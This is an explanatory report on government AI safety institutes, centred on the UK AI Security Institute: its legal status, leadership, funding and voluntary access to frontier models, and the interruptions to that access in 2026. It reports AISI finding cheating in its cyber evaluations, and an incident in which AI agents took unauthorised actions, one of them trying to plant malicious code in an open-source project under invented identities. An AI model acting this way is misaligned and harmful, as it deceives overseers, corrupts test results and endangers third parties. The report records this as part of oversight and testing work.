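# Government AI Safety Institutes: Political Direction, Missing Enforcement Powers and the UK Case

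## What government AI safety institutes are and where they came from

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and researches how to run such tests well. The United Kingdom set up the first one in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore then set up their own, based on the British one, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies.

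Ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose models it tests.

### Frontier models and evaluations

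These institutes mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Because models keep improving, one that qualified as frontier in 2023 would not qualify now. The British government acknowledged from the start that people disagree about the term. Its policy paper founding AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also allowed for narrower systems, built for one task, if their potential for harm was high.

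An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. To measure an ability, testers typically give the model a task, some tools and a set amount of computing power, let it try several times, and count the successes. They may switch the safeguards off to learn what the underlying model can do, or leave them on and try to get past them. The two results are easy to confuse, but a model can be very good at breaking into computers and still refuse nearly everyone who asks it to.

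When testers do this before the developer releases the model, it is pre-deployment testing. The founding paper named four areas for AISI's early evaluations:

- abilities that malicious people could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
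- loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop it

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Developers already ran tests like these in 2023, but the UK government gave several reasons to fund more. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The companies had no common standard of quality, which made their results hard to compare, and they were under commercial pressure. Some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge, which ministers argued only governments have. A government also needed to understand the technology to write good rules for it.

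The point about sensitive knowledge is probably the hardest to answer. A private auditor could in principle deal with unverified results and commercial pressure, but without the knowledge that governments keep secret, it would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work.

A government tester can verify a company's results only if it has access to the model. Ministers acknowledged that AISI's work would depend on access to frontier systems, and they planned to ask developers for it. This is usually called voluntary access, meaning that a developer grants access by agreement and may lawfully refuse or withdraw it.

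These are all reasons for a tester to be independent of AI companies, but they don't justify independence from ministers. AISI's founders put it inside a government department.

### From a taskforce to an international network

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce researched the safety of advanced AI, looked for uses of AI in public services, and worked to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. The leading AI companies pledged to give it priority access to their systems.

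In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI kept the taskforce's safety work, research team and chair, Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's other two jobs went to policy teams in DSIT. The companies' pledge did not automatically apply to AISI, and the government wrote only that it would seek the same access for the new institute. Countries at the summit also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the writing group, and AISI housed the secretariat.

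The American counterpart dates from the same week. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* says that the US government announced it at the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Its initial funding, about $10 million in March 2024, was much less than AISI's.

The US institute's name has changed twice. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though recent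 work on that page still appears under the initials CAISI.

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The trade news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

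The network produces guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, which coincided with the network's first best-practice document. The document is intended for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and do elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model so that a test does not understate its abilities.

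### AISI's three jobs, and the one it did not get

Ministers gave AISI three initial functions and a broad mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

The first was to develop and run evaluations. The second was to carry out basic research on AI safety, partly to find out what fundamental limits evaluations might have. The third was to share information voluntarily with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public. The UK government imagined AISI as a go-between in this third role. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what rival developers can tell one another, but a trusted public body could pass on what they all needed to know.

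Ministers wrote, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." AISI would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. The same paper stated that evaluations were not pass/fail tests.

That position combines two separate ideas. The first, which is scientific, is that a careful tester should not certify a model as safe. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model is unable to, since a better prompt or a bigger budget might have succeeded. The second is that the tester should have no say over release. This does not follow from the first, because a public body could refuse ever to call a model safe and still have the power to hold back one it had found to be dangerous. Leaving AISI without that power was a policy choice. Ministers did say they were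 developing processes for companies to respond to AISI's findings and act on the risks that governments identified, but a policy paper cannot oblige a company to do so.

The position has hardly changed since. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published that October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, rate AISI's record highly and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing. They point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill.

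### What an evaluation produces

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the American company Anthropic. One test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No model had completed it before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

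AISI's product is a success rate under stated conditions, and those conditions matter a lot. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit, which suggests that an attacker with more money would do better. The sample was also small, so the standard 95% confidence interval around 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7% to 65%.

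A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it completed the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Some of that rise could be due to chance because the samples are small, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

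Even if the true rate were exactly 30%, whether that is acceptable would depend on who will get the model, how well its safeguards hold, how many real networks are as weakly defended as the simulated one, and how much the same ability helps defenders find their own weak points first. More testing could settle some of this, but a person still has to weigh the benefit against the harm. AISI did not do that in April. The advice it published with the result told organisations that might be targets to install security updates, control access and keep logs. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. When AISI tests a model and the decision is whether to release it, the developer is the one who can say which results would change that decision.

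The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so these figures do not show what a member of the public could get them to do.

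AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

### Testers, coordinating bodies and regulators

Public bodies that deal with AI do different work, though people often discuss them as if they did the same. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when a company refuses a request.

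AISI tests models but has no legal power, so if a company refuses to provide a model, AISI goes without it. The international network is a coordinating body whose guidance evaluators can ignore, so its influence depends on people finding its methods worth adopting. Voluntary technical standards work in much the same way, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or apply binding rules and to act against those who break them, so a company that refuses a regulator can face a penalty. The EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is a regulator in this sense.

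Institutions do not always fit a single category. According to NIST, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and also helps industry write voluntary standards. The European Union belongs to the same network as Britain and the United States, so membership is little indication of what a member can enforce.

An institute with no power over companies can still be under political control. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. AISI is part of a department run by a minister. It therefore matters both what an institute of this kind can require others to do and who can direct its work.

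## Legal form, leadership and money: who can change an institute, and how

Ministers set up AISI in 2023 by a policy decision, without an Act of Parliament. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to another part of government by announcement. Some British public bodies have much stronger protection.

### The forms a UK public body can take

British public bodies differ mainly in how independent they are of the minister responsible for them. On 14 July 2026, DSIT (2026) published a statement of who answered to Parliament for its spending, which also listed the separate bodies it oversaw. AISI is not on the list because it was a directorate, an ordinary unit of the department run by a director.

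A unit like this has no legal existence of its own. Its staff are civil servants who report up through directors and directors general to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. Ministers can change its remit by asking officials for different work, and can close it without legislation. The department sets the unit's budget from the total Parliament votes, and senior officials can move its director to another job.

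An executive agency, such as the Met Office, is legally part of a department but has its own chief executive, who runs a defined service. The agency and the department agree a framework document that records the agency's remit. DSIT described its agencies as operationally independent, but ministers can end that independence. On 13 October 2025 the government announced that it would absorb Building Digital UK, the agency responsible for extending fast broadband, into DSIT, and it did so on 1 November. DSIT absorbed the UK Space Agency in April 2026.

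A non-departmental public body is more independent of ministers. It has an independent board and receives a grant from the department. Some of these bodies were created administratively, but Parliament established others by Act, and ministers need legislation to change what the Act lays down. For example, the 2022 Act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, lets a minister dissolve it by regulations, but only after ten years. Ministers still appoint ARIA's chair and decide how much money it gets.

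Statutory regulators overlap with these categories because they are defined by their legal powers. Acts of Parliament set the duties of Ofcom, the communications regulator, so ministers cannot remove a duty by announcement, but they do appoint its chair and the other non-executive members of its board. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has had stronger protection, because removal from office under the Data Protection Act 2018 required a request to the monarch from both Houses of Parliament.

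AISI has the least protective of these legal forms, but the form has advantages for a new body. Ministers could set AISI up within months, whereas ARIA needed an Act before it could start. AISI's staff also work alongside the officials they advise.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

The government announced AISI's move on 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's own website still describes it as part of DSIT, but its page on GOV.UK, the government's main website, places it in the Cabinet Office, which fits the announced change.

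The same announcement abolished DSIT. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, divides the department's work three ways:

- Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department.
- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

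A Prime Minister can reorganise departments in this way without asking Parliament, which often hears about such changes afterwards. In *Tuesday 14th April 2026*, a written statement, Starmer (2026) told Parliament that a national security fund had already moved from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office. In July 2026 the King swore in Jonathan Reynolds as secretary of state for the renamed business department on the day of the announcement (Privy Council, 2026).

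A prime minister can create a department before the legal paperwork is complete. Rishi Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023, but the order that dealt with the new ministers' legal functions, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), did not come into force until 3 May. Such orders matter most where an Act gives a power to a particular minister, and AISI had no such powers to transfer.

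The government's fact sheet presents the move as part of an effort to drive AI strategy from the centre and speed up the civil service's use of AI, which has little to do with testing models. A new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce that became AISI, will lead on strategy and on AI's "opportunities" for growth and public services. None of this explains why an institute that looks for dangers in AI would work better in the Cabinet Office, although being close to the Prime Minister may well help it be heard.

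In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop called the abolition a mistake. She argued that DSIT had only just got through the disruption of being set up, and that such restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. She also pointed out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which has the Government Digital Service. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Dunlop's argument is about DSIT as a whole, and AISI could still gain from the change even if she is right.

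### The people in charge

AISI's founding director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the Prime Minister's private office. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists his responsibilities as "AI opportunities" and AISI, so the same official was responsible for promoting AI and for the institute that tests it. Adam Beaumont took over as AISI's interim director. He had been head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

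In June 2026 DSIT advertised for a permanent director in AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, promising recruitment on merit through fair and open competition and offering £100,000 to £162,500 a year. The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and would share leadership of the institute equally with a chief research officer, a post advertised separately in AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*. DSIT expected the director to stay for at least three years, but said this did not contractually bind either side.

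Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment but not whether he had won the advertised competition. According to his profile at the Oxford Martin School, he led the work of setting up AISI while he was Sunak's adviser on AI. Before that he had been a special adviser to a Conservative minister and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union.

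He had returned to government five months earlier, under Labour, as a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department would not say whether it had advertised that post or considered anyone else, only that it had followed civil service rules. The job included attracting investment in AI, which is a different aim from looking for a model's dangers. Governments of two different parties chose him, which is some evidence that neither saw the role as partisan.

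Nate Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran AISI's technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He became chief strategy officer in August 2026. When AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, it introduced both men as its "Directors". Director is also a civil service grade, so the plural may refer to their rank rather than to a change in how AISI is led.

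Jade Leung, the vice-chair, has worked for AISI and the Prime Minister at the same time. She led governance work at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, reporting to him and to the technology secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named her vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and did not mention a competition for either role.

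These overlapping jobs have probably helped AISI's findings reach the Prime Minister quickly. They also mean that one of AISI's leaders advises the taskforce responsible for the government's wider AI strategy. The positions of Leung and the two directors depend on the government's continued confidence in them. They may have ordinary employment rights, but no Act gives them a fixed term or limits the grounds for removing them.

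### Hiring outside the usual rules

The law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. AISI found this difficult because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, which can exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it.

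The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of "class approvals". These let a department make several appointments without open competition, and without asking the Commission about each person, as long as it keeps to agreed conditions. AISI's conditions covered the type of role and how candidates were selected, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report regularly on its appointments. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot and then offer class approvals to other organisations.

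The Civil Service Commission (2024) explained in a letter to departments that they can approve exceptions below the grade of director themselves, for up to two years. At that grade or above, the Commission has to agree. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers reports from April to September 2025, lists 15 temporary AISI appointments made this way, each for 24 months. They included the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several engineers on a director's pay or grade. The other appointments on the list, in other departments and programmes, were all secondments.

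AISI could probably not have built its technical team without these exceptions. Even with them, it pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The exceptions also leave AISI dependent on people whose terms end after two years. Those 15 terms should run out in 2027, and AISI can keep the same people only if it gets a new approval or they successfully apply for another post. A government that wanted a smaller AISI could let the contracts expire.

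Ministers can also bring in specialists without competition for up to two years if the Commission agrees, according to *Civil Servants*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Gould, 2025). The Commission is therefore a check on appointments to AISI, but its job is to protect fair recruitment, not to decide what AISI studies or whether it should exist.

### Budget and staff

AISI has about 200 staff, by the count in the June 2026 advertisement. Its known funding comes from a series of announcements:

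- The taskforce's initial £100 million also had to cover work that AISI did not inherit.
- The 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.
- In October 2026 the Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

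These sums are allocations and do not show what AISI spent in a given year. The Spending Review set day-to-day budgets for the three years from April 2026, so an even split of the £240 million would give AISI about £80 million a year. The Treasury did not state a period for the new £120 million. If that money covered the same three years, the average would rise to £120 million a year, but over a longer period the increase would be smaller.

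A larger figure is also in circulation. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Burnham's office wrote that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Budget itself was on 28 October. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gives the main security items:

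- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for AI-powered cyber defences
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls
- £24 million for cyber security in public services

These add up to £479 million, close enough to suggest where the £500 million came from, although the Prime Minister's Office did not mention biosecurity. If so, AISI's share would be about a quarter. The office also wrote that the money came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. That is less than the £240 million reported for AISI alone, so the two figures must cover different spending.

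The Budget funded the £40 million unit separately from AISI, even though the unit's work is close to loss of control, one of the subjects ministers gave AISI in 2023. Ministers can shape an institute by creating another body to do related work, without changing the institute's own budget.

### Legal basis in other countries

Most of the other institutes also began with a government decision rather than an Act. The US Department of Commerce said the American institute, now CAISI, was established "at the direction of President Biden", and the Commerce Secretary announced its first leaders. A later president can therefore change the institute's direction.

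The table shows how each government set up its institute, along with any later law that mentions it.

| Institute | Host body | Legal basis | Who appoints the head | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office, under civil service rules | Treasury and Cabinet Office, within totals that Parliament votes |
| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Presidential direction | Commerce Department | Congress funds NIST, which funds the centre |
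| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a state agency | Government decision | The host agency | Ministries, through the host agency |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body | Government decision in 2024; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run such an institute | The host institute, under the science ministry | Science ministry, through the host institute |
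| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | Government decision | The department | Federal budget |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing research centre | The university | Government research grants |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision in 2024; the EU's AI Act refers to the office and its tasks | The Commission | The Commission, within a budget that the European Parliament and member states adopt |

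Only South Korea and the European Union have legislation that provides for their AI safety body, and neither law makes it independent. The Korean Act permits the minister to run an institute but does not require it. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which chooses its head and can reorganise it. But the Commission cannot drop the tasks that the AI Act gives the Office, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

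Singapore's arrangement puts a university between ministers and the institute's staff. That may make it harder for a minister to replace its head, but a centre that depends on government grants still risks not getting the next one.

### What a minister could do to AISI tomorrow

Suppose that the Prime Minister wanted to change AISI tomorrow. With an announcement, or an instruction to officials, the government could:

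- move AISI to another department, as Burnham did in July
- rename it or give it different subjects to study
- merge it with another team, or close it
- have officials move its directors to other jobs and start recruiting replacements
- reduce its share of the Cabinet Office's budget, within Treasury rules
- stop renewing its temporary staff

The Prime Minister decides whether to move AISI between departments, while the AI minister could more easily change its priorities. New appointments would still have to follow the civil service's recruitment rules, with the Commission's agreement where necessary.

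The government would need Parliament to pass legislation if it wanted to:

- compel a developer to hand over a model, and penalise one that refused
- give AISI the power to delay a release
- guarantee the director a term of office, with dismissal only on stated grounds
- prevent a later Prime Minister from closing AISI by announcement

Parliament would also have to vote the money if AISI needed more than the Cabinet Office could find within its existing total.

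Ministers can therefore weaken AISI on their own, but they need Parliament to give it legal powers or lasting protection. Proposals to put it on a statutory footing, with duties or powers set out in an Act, are meant to change this.

In practice, ministers have reasons not to close AISI. Many of its specialists could earn more elsewhere and would be hard to rehire, the developers that share models with it would have no equivalent British body to deal with, and MPs would ask why the government had just promised it another £120 million. These are good reasons to expect AISI to survive for now, but they depend on ministers continuing to value its work, and they protect it much less against a quiet change of priorities than against closure.

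## How the UK institute gets to test a model, and how access was interrupted in 2026

Ministers decide what AISI studies and how much money it gets, but the models it tests belong to private companies, most of them American. AISI gets early versions by agreement with those companies. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

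### What the developers have agreed to

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA. The agreements differ in scope. On its website, AISI describes its December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind as a research memorandum of understanding. The Microsoft partnership, from May 2026, covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can cope with AI's effects.

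A memorandum of understanding normally records what two sides intend to do, without creating duties that a court would enforce. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic also calls it voluntary in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, as does OpenAI in its own account. Even a developer that has signed an agreement can therefore refuse to give AISI access to its next model.

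Developers also benefit from this testing. Anthropic credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). OpenAI adds that stronger safeguards have a commercial benefit because they encourage more people to use AI. These are good reasons to share a model when nobody objects, but they are probably too weak to make an American company defy its own government.

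### What a developer hands over

The value of a test depends a lot on the kind of access behind it.

The most basic kind of access is the interface that customers use, with the safeguards on. AISI needs no special agreement for this once a model is on sale. It doesn't need one for open-weight models either, because their developers publish the model files. In July 2026 AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. So if every American developer stopped cooperating, AISI could still get a rough picture of what frontier models can do, some months late.

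To test for dangerous abilities, AISI also wants a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows vetted researchers to do. So a tester with access only to Fable would often get refusals.

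Developers can share internal information too. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance, test models with no guardrails and access to the models it uses to monitor safety. Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards and data from its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. This lets testers look for weaknesses in a safeguard's design, which they would otherwise have to infer from what it blocks.

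Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test its systems at various stages of development, so the institutes could report problems in time for the company to fix them before launch. AISI can run many of the same tests after a release, but by then people are already using the model.

### How long AISI gets, and what it does with the time

Developers set the timetable for testing because they choose the release date. AISI had four days in November 2026 with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on a user's behalf, from May to August 2025. That work was a collaboration to test and improve safeguards against biological misuse, so the two periods aren't directly comparable.

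Four days is a short time for this kind of testing. A quick test with a low limit on computing power can understate the danger. Evaluators also need time to check how a model reached its answers before they trust its success rate, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI has released two free tools that should help:

- Optstop keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise.
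- Transect helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did and check their interpretation against the record.

Preparation probably matters more than either, because AISI could not have built a test like Zero Energy in the days between receiving a model and its release.

The range of tests has grown since May 2024, when AISI described its work on agents, safeguards, and cyber, chemical and biological abilities. By November 2025 it was also publishing alignment evaluations, which look for models that act against their users' intentions. In July 2026 it described testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems, work that outsiders can't do without the company's help.

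AISI then tells the developer what it found. OpenAI describes "rapid feedback loops" for fixing vulnerabilities, and Ticong writes that findings from the government tests led Anthropic to change its defences. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers defeated safeguards in about six hours and shared their findings with the company. The developer decides what to change and whether to postpone the launch.

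### The record up to August 2026

After the companies' pledge to the 2023 taskforce, leading developers and governments agreed at the Bletchley summit to work together on testing. Neither promise was a contract with AISI.

In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let AISI test their models before release. Both accounts can be true, because AISI could have started with one company while others withheld access.

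Also in April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They published their first joint pre-deployment reports that November and December. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, later confirmed that the two institutes had worked together on the 2025 evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic systems.

AISI also got faster at publishing its results. It published those for Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos*.

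The table gives the best-documented tests from this period.

| Date | Model | What AISI tested | Access or timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (published) | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint evaluation with the US institute | Before release | AI Security Institute |
| December 2024 (published) | OpenAI's o1 | Joint evaluation with the US institute | Before release | AI Security Institute |
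| May to August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse | Versions without guardrails, prototypes and internal guidance | CyberScoop |
| November 2025 (published) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Alignment | A pre-release snapshot | AI Security Institute |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities | Results within six days of the announcement | Tech Policy Press |
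| May 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities, including the first completed attack on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts | A month after the first version | Shah |

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That total does not show how many AISI tested before release.

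In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters journalist Sandle that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He called this unique outside the United States. Asked about regulation, he said the government would look at it if the voluntary system stopped being the right way to protect the public. Four weeks later Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not tested.

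### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared that US developers were becoming protectionist.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Next Web, in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, made the broader claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of patchy access in 2024.

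Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1. Its launch post described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Users had to join either a defensive cybersecurity scheme or a life sciences scheme. Anthropic had developed the life sciences scheme with the US government.

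That restriction does not fully explain AISI's exclusion. Anthropic had also limited the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations after a government review, yet AISI was able to test it. Ticong asks what made Mythos 5.1 different.

An incident at AISI itself may explain why access was interrupted. During cyber tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls had contributed to the incident, along with the model's own behaviour, and paused some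 external cyber evaluations.

Anthropic did not cite this incident as the reason for the interruption in access, and Politico's later reporting suggested that the White House was the cause. Still, a developer could reasonably hesitate to send a more capable model to a laboratory where this had just happened.

The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release on 3 September. At that point, outsiders could still see the handling of Mythos 5.1 as one company's decision about one model.

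### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

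The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The administration official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

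Some of this can be justified. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, the US government has an interest in repairing its own systems before more people get access to the model. That is a reason to give US agencies a head start, but it has to end early enough for AISI to test the model before launch. If US agencies had taken four more days over GPT-6.2 Astra in November, AISI could have lost its whole testing period unless OpenAI delayed the launch.

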